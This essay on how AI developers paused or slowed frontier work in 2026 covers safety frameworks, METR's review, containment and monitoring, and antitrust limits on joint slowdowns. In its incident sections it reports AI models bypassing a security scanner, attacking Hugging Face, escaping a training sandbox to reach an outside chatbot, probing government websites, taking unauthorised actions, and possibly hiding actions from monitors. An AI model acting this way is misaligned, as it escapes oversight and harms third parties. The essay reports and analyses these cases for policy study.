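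In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's separate estimate of the acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3, a range too wide to show whether the company was above or below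 2.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this on forecasts for models it had yet to build and on the overall pace of its research, not on the performance of its existing models. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think this model, its newest release, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the statement to the SEC concerns the direction of the company's research. Using forecasts also avoids waiting for benchmark results, which arrive after the research that produced them. However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic had redacted some of its own from what METR could publish.

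No pause followed automatically. At this threshold, the policy calls for logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also calls for ambitious security research, alignment assessments and better searches for ways around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company finished an automated system for finding such weaknesses, completing a related goal early. The aim was to match or beat the combined efforts of outside bug hunters. The promises to delay still depend on whether Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had already promised a report on where the company stood against its policy,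 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next training run and raised the standards it requires before training. Its written conditions did not clearly require either step, so the decision is an encouraging sign about its current leaders but weaker evidence of what the policy would make reluctant leaders do.

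### OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. AI that improves itself would reach that level if, for example, it cut the time needed for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. That is a much larger acceleration than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, so a developer could pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's promise to halt applied.

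OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making the change, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium risk".

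OpenAI and Anthropic both let a rival's conduct weaken their promises, but they treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI's requirements apply unless it can confirm that a rival has acted recklessly. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. A company that knew little about its competitors would therefore have to hold back under OpenAI's 2025 text but could carry on under Anthropic's current one.

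In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company connected this finding and the Hugging Face incident to its work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It also said it would rewrite the framework, and it suspended some work in the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI, which had not been monitoring the model that escaped, made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

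On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. It could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then set out the safeguards it required and released the model. The 2025 promise allows this, since development may resume once the company has specified an adequate standard. OpenAI writes the standard and judges its own compliance. This arrangement can restrain the company if meeting the standard takes time, but the company decides how long the stop lasts.

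By 18 November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. When it published that framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law required.

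### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches a relevant level, and it has extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The first version, from May 2024, was more direct about stopping. The company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or introduce extra protocols. In 2025 it also wrote that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

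Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 has the plainest instruction to stop. Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and it cannot reduce the risk enough. It does not release a model that gives significant help towards such a scenario without making it possible. A model adds no unique ability if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so a rival's reckless release could free Meta to continue without any special exception.

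xAI relied mainly on test scores in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. One condition for deployment was that a model lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A numerical limit is easy to check, but this one would admit a model that lied 49 percent of the time. The framework also describes temporarily shutting down a running system that would materially raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

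| Company and text | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Effect of a rival's conduct | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that crosses the automated-research threshold, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and trust too | No duty to delay if a careless rival is close | An outside reviewer, if redactions hide important evidence about a highly capable model |
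| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | Critical capability without a specified standard of safeguards; High capability blocks release until safeguards are ready | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can overrule them | OpenAI may lower safeguards after confirming a rival's reckless release | Outside assessors whom OpenAI admits |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Internal governance bodies | Adoption of the protocols may depend on others | The company, which aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
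| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Senior company leaders | Equivalent help available elsewhere can remove the trigger | The company |
| xAI, August 2025 | Test scores beyond set limits before deployment; a running system that could bring on a catastrophe | The company | The limits apply to its own models' scores | The company, and outsiders it chooses to admit |

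The last three texts date from before the incidents of summer 2026. In every row, the company that would lose money by stopping also decides whether it must stop. Outside checks are growing, however. In November OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the pilot's rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can examine and criticise a decision to continue, but they do not make it.

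### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

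A capability threshold is based on whether a model can do something dangerous, while a safety case requires the developer to show why going ahead is safe enough. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot reach outside systems while it learns. The supporting claims would be that the isolated environment, or sandbox, holds and that monitors would catch an attempt to leave it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out, which provides evidence for the claim that the sandbox holds. If a test shows that a model can escape, the safety case fails and the run should wait.

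Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument. Its section on misaligned models relies on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four claims support that second judgement, each stated less strongly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent, but they add up to much less if one hidden fault, such as a model recognising tests and behaving well in them, would defeat several at once. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations.

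OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation will be hard, because new abilities emerge as models grow. A developer in the middle of a training run has to argue that a model is safe while it is still changing, whereas an aircraft maker can examine a finished design. There is also no agreed measure of success. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

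OpenAI's proposal covers reinforcement learning, so a company could start an expensive pretraining run without the same paperwork. The proposal also doesn't specify who would reject a weak case. OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify these practices, and by November it listed safety cases among its new processes. As long as the same company writes and approves the case, the requirement can slow a careful developer without stopping a careless one. It would become a full halting condition if an outside body had the power to reject the case. Anthropic already writes that third parties should ideally determine whether such arguments are adequate.

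### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

AI companies made an earlier set of promises to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well sixteen companies kept them by scoring their public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

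A zero on that rubric means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scores zero may still have good security that it doesn't describe. A company can also earn points for a well-written policy that its employees ignore. The study is good evidence that companies carry out voluntary promises unevenly and that outsiders can't confirm many of them. But the White House commitments contained no promise to stop, so the study did not test whether a company would give up a valuable model.

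The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public material and survey responses. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company received better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The grades cover both a company's plans and its conduct, so a company can lose marks for a weak plan without having broken any promise. They also depend on what the experts consider adequate, and the institute is an advocate in this dispute.

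METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in November 2026, examined a single company in more depth. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so it could challenge Anthropic's judgement about the research threshold, which reviewers scoring companies from public documents could not do. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material was important to its conclusions. The review covered one section of the report and the models as they stood in July.

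Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside check of whether it has followed its main procedures, which it describes as covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that the right people signed a risk report on time even if they had approved a dangerous model. Situations that would test a promise to stop are rare, and companies can revise the promise before one arises, as Anthropic did in February, so that an auditor using the new text would find no breach.

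## When developers have actually paused or held back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training runs, postponed others and kept a new model from the public. Each time, the company stopped one stage of development or one group of models, continued other work, and decided for itself when to resume. Neither company halted a whole development cycle, from pretraining through testing and release to work on the next model. Most of these stops followed an incident or an alarming test result. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next pretraining run is the clearest example of a slowdown that was not forced by an incident.

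Earlier examples were smaller and involved delayed releases. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, recounts that he delayed the launch even though rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Five months later, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, one that anyone can download, indefinitely for extra safety checks. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* quotes him explaining that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. It also quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark, who said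 the team needed more time to perfect the model, so safety was probably not the only motive.

The stops of 2026 reached further back into development. Several of OpenAI's overlapped, since its summer slowdown had more than one part.

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued | Who decided to resume; outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Internal use of one model | The model knowingly bypassed a security scanner | Temporary | Limited internal use, once access returned | OpenAI; none known |
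| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training, other research, products | OpenAI; none known |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | At most about five and a half weeks | Smaller runs and tests | OpenAI; none known |
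| OpenAI, August to 3 September | Many training and testing jobs involving Astra, and its release | Possible "Critical" hacking ability, identified on 7 August | 27 days until release | Jobs that met the new security rules | OpenAI; none known |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Other training | Anthropic; none known |
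| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An internal model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Six to eleven days | Work on less capable models | OpenAI; none known |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers | Open-ended | Frontier training, from 1 October | OpenAI; none known |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and releases | Anthropic; none known |

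### OpenAI's summer slowdown

In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal use of a model that knowingly worked around a security scanner, and that it had since restored limited access, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI imposed a wider stop, halting every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI wrote that it restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work one job at a time.

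OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its staff used the time to harden the training environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring to more of the work. In its policy newsletter, OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Some coverage made it sound larger. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report, described OpenAI as holding off on the biggest training run it had ever planned. OpenAI had referred to its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and its announcement didn't mention any halt to pretraining.

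OpenAI kept that large run on hold after the two weeks ended and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace. The hold lasted 38 days if it began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it may have been shorter.

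OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it had paused. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), but that the incident had underscored their urgency. Two weeks later the company wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. Altman said more generally that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. The company's later account fits the work it did during the pause, most of which was meant to keep agents inside their environments and catch them if they left.

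The other trigger was Astra, a model that OpenAI determined on 7 August might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. This appears to be the only pause of 2026 that a company's written promise required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that it may also be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Some work on Astra already met the stricter security standard and continued. A significant number of jobs waited until OpenAI had moved them into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

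OpenAI's tests offer some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor by the time of its release. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra did so in none. But OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, so a two-week pause can explain only a small part of it. The tests were also modelled on one known incident, which makes them a limited guide to what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

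Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from an ordinary delay. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collected reactions to OpenAI's August announcement of a two-week pause in frontier model training. Some readers asked how OpenAI would prove it had finished its security work, and others suspected marketing. One wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain failed training runs. Investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time. Its revenue had risen 18 percent in the second quarter but remained well behind Anthropic's. This gave the company reason to avoid unnecessary delays, but also to prefer a flattering explanation for unavoidable ones. OpenAI's detailed account of its new controls makes a pure cover story unlikely, but it doesn't show how much training the company would otherwise have done in those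 two weeks.

### Anthropic's pause after its own incidents

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The pause followed two incidents the company had disclosed in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Nolan describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

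Anthropic announced its pause around the beginning of September, weeks after the incidents, so a rival that wanted to match it could not have known about it while it was happening. The two laboratories may have held back at the same time without either being sure that the other was doing so, and neither has presented its pause as a response to the other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can depend on quick reactions, which announcements made afterwards do little to allow.

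### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline and contacted an external chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

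In August, OpenAI had set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In September, OpenAI met the target for raising an alert but missed the one for pausing the activity. The August work had therefore improved its ability to detect an escape more than its ability to stop one.

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. A few hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Many reports connected the two announcements, but OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company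 said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed and other problems emerged.

This stop covered training, testing and some internal use at once, more stages than any other stop in 2026. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted only six days counting from the announcement, or eleven counting from the escape. Before restarting, the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that many web systems use, could have let attackers run their own code on those systems. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about it.

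OpenAI waited until late October to announce that it had ended its pause and resumed training at least three weeks earlier. The Indian Express covered the announcement in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The review was separate from the pause, so it does not confirm that OpenAI met its own conditions for restarting.

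OpenAI planned a new training run with additional alignment work rather than resume training the model that escaped. This meant giving up at least some of what it had spent on the old run, which made it a more expensive decision than pausing a run for a week and then resuming it.

### Models held back from customers

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI resumed frontier training three days later, so halting the rollout did not necessarily delay its next model.

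OpenAI had taken a milder step with Astra in early September. It released the model but gave its advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow for people who defend computer systems. A restricted release like this can reduce misuse but does little to slow development.

OpenAI's August pause, by contrast, interrupted training. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later launches, Yicai reported. OpenAI had already trained the model it was about to sell, and the paused runs were for later versions of Astra. Counting launches therefore won't show whether a company has slowed its future work, because it can do so without a visible gap in its products, or withhold a product while that work continues.

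It is hard to tell how much employees' objections influence such decisions. The concerns behind the GPT-6.1 decision came from inside the company. In the summer, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

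Lotz summarises two Axios reports from late November on the laboratories' internal debates. One concerned unreleased models and the widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. In the other, Madison Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei objected to that reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. As Lotz recounts it, the argument inside Anthropic was about what people should do once superintelligence exists, not about whether the company should stop training.

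### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the run would start in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had raised the standards it required before training the next generation and did not yet meet them. It wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

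Dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the new start date does. A delayed run can begin at full speed in January, but the transferred employees will not contribute to capability work until they return to it.

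Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps to write. For alignment, the company is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Before building a major new algorithm into training, it assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether people can monitor the models that use it.

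Much of this has to happen before pretraining begins for the next model to benefit. Changes to the data help only if Anthropic makes them before the model trains on it, and thieves could copy the weights of a half-trained model as easily as those of a finished one. Delaying pretraining was therefore much more useful than starting on schedule and postponing the release would have been.

Other work continued, including smaller-scale research that Amodei expects to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. He says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic itself will judge whether that progress is sufficient, but the January date is at least public. If the run starts on time, outsiders can ask what changed, which they could not do if a company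 revealed a pause only after ending it.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are so close together. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. The actual loss depends on how much time the smaller research recovers and on whether OpenAI or Google uses the time to catch up.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, goes further than other accounts in saying that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially, but it also notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its strongest lines, Mythos and Fable. Mathur, Lotz and UA.News all say the delay was to pretraining. Unless Anthropic publishes clearer terms, the claim of a general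 release pause is too uncertain to count as a separate pause.

The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, but its market value fell from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay. A chief executive takes some risk in telling new shareholders about an expensive delay, which makes the decision more credible. But the money Anthropic had just raised also made a six-week delay much easier to afford.

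Critics thought the step was too small. Senator Sanders replied that someone racing towards a cliff brakes and does not "just ease up on the gas pedal", according to Common Dreams. If a model more capable than today's would be uncontrollable, starting to train it six weeks later helps only if Anthropic can use the time to make it substantially safer. Amodei believes it can, but by early December the company had not yet shown results from the extra weeks.

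### Whether development slowed

The companies that paused went on releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September. Anthropic followed Astra with Claude Opus 5.5. It had also released Claude Haiku 5.5 by 7 October (Willison, 2026), and it released Mythos 5.2 in November.

Meta was moving faster than OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies' pace in August, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September. The research firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on the version of its Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests, that was in use when Astra launched. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same score. Willison records that Fable 5.1 scored five points higher than Astra and that Muse Spark 1.3 was also ahead of it.

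Taken with Astra's other scores, those results do not suggest that OpenAI lost progress by holding back. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 78.5. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs, Astra reached 99.2 percent within four attempts, compared with Sol's 68.7. It also handled very long documents much better. OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking ability, one of the areas in which the released model had improved most. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised AI training chips.

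Research inside OpenAI did not obviously slow down either. In mid-August, around the time of the pause, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began tracking it, according to Fortune (2026). The median researcher had used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, that researcher used them every day, consuming more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The most active tenth used $7,000 or more a day. These figures measure activity, and some of the extra experiments may have been the small-scale safety tests OpenAI was running while its large run waited. But the figures do show that researchers still had plenty to do while one kind of training was paused.

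The pauses were also brief. OpenAI's August and September pauses add up to between 20 and 25 days, or 13 to 16 percent of the five months from July to November, and they stopped only part of the company's work.

Anthropic's delay also looks small compared with the speedup METR estimated. Suppose the company improved at METR's estimated doubled rate for a year, but made no progress for six full weeks. In the other 46 weeks, it would still make as much progress as it previously made in 92, or about 1.8 times the old yearly rate. It would have to stop for half the year to return to the old rate through stoppages alone. METR's estimate is rough, but the calculation shows how a company can sincerely hold back and still move faster than before. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly objects that the law Amodei proposes would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

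OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. The companies' conduct that autumn fit this view, since they made some sacrifices. But it also fit a continuing race in which each company stopped when its own safeguards failed and restarted as soon as it judged them fixed.

The models released in autumn 2026 do not show how much the pauses achieved, because the companies had done much of the training before they slowed down. The effect of OpenAI's August hold would show up in later versions of Astra. If Anthropic's six-week pause had a visible effect, it should be a later launch in 2027, but outsiders could recognize the delay only if they knew when the company had originally planned to release the model.

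## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Every developer that paused in 2026 made the decision alone, which American law generally allows. An agreement among competitors to slow down is much riskier, because antitrust law treats such agreements as a threat to customers. This is a problem for anyone who wants a slowdown before legislation. Gan's model supports a limit that binds every laboratory, but without a government order the companies could create one only by agreeing on it.

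### What a joint slowdown would involve

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison names Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic among the signatories. The letter warned of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that the world currently lacks for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later.

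Amodei proposed something more definite in his September essay, which sets out three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access close to an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
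3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. Only the second involves competitors restraining one another, and he concedes that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, companies could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified alignment tests before further development. They could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted companies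 to start on common standards while legislation was pending, because passing laws takes time.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already described how a joint stop could work. The stop would begin after a failed test instead of on a fixed date.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development.
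3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, it held back only its own work. Under this scheme, Anthropic, Google and the others would have had to stop any work likely to produce the same ability. A company that expects to fall behind its rivals if it reports a failure has a reason to test less thoroughly. The shared pause weakens that reason because the rivals must stop too.

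Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of a scheme for AI developers to pause. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could instead agree to pause under stated conditions, or hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A single auditor could warn every company of a danger without showing it its rivals' full results, but the companies would still be agreeing to stop. Alaga and Schuett say antitrust law is a particular obstacle to their scheme.

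### How the Sherman Act applies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains trade, so the Supreme Court reads the statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that companies agreed and that their agreement was unreasonable. A court can infer an unwritten agreement from what the companies said and did. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their losses.

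Suppose the leading developers are considering two agreements. Under one, they would share the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities with each other. Under the other, for three months, none of them would train a model using more than a set amount of computing power.

Courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal automatically, or *per se*, without examining their effects. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, bid rigging and restrictions on output. The three-month limit resembles a restriction on output, because rivals would be agreeing to develop less than they would if they were competing. The firm thinks a safety justification would probably not save the limit if a court classed it as a "naked" restraint, one whose only purpose is to suppress competition. The developers would answer that customers could still buy every existing model and that the purpose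 was to prevent accidents. They could add that courts usually reserve automatic illegality for arrangements they know well, and a joint limit on AI training is new. Sharing test results does not restrict anyone's output, so it is unlikely to be automatically illegal unless the exchange conceals an agreement to hold back.

Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then give a procompetitive justification, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit.

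A court would probably find at the first stage that the three-month limit harms competition, because the companies agreeing to it would include most of those able to build frontier models, and customers would wait longer for better ones. Justifying the limit would be even harder. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not accept the danger of competition as a defence. An unnamed expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may stop courts from weighing a different kind of benefit, such as safety, against a loss of competition.

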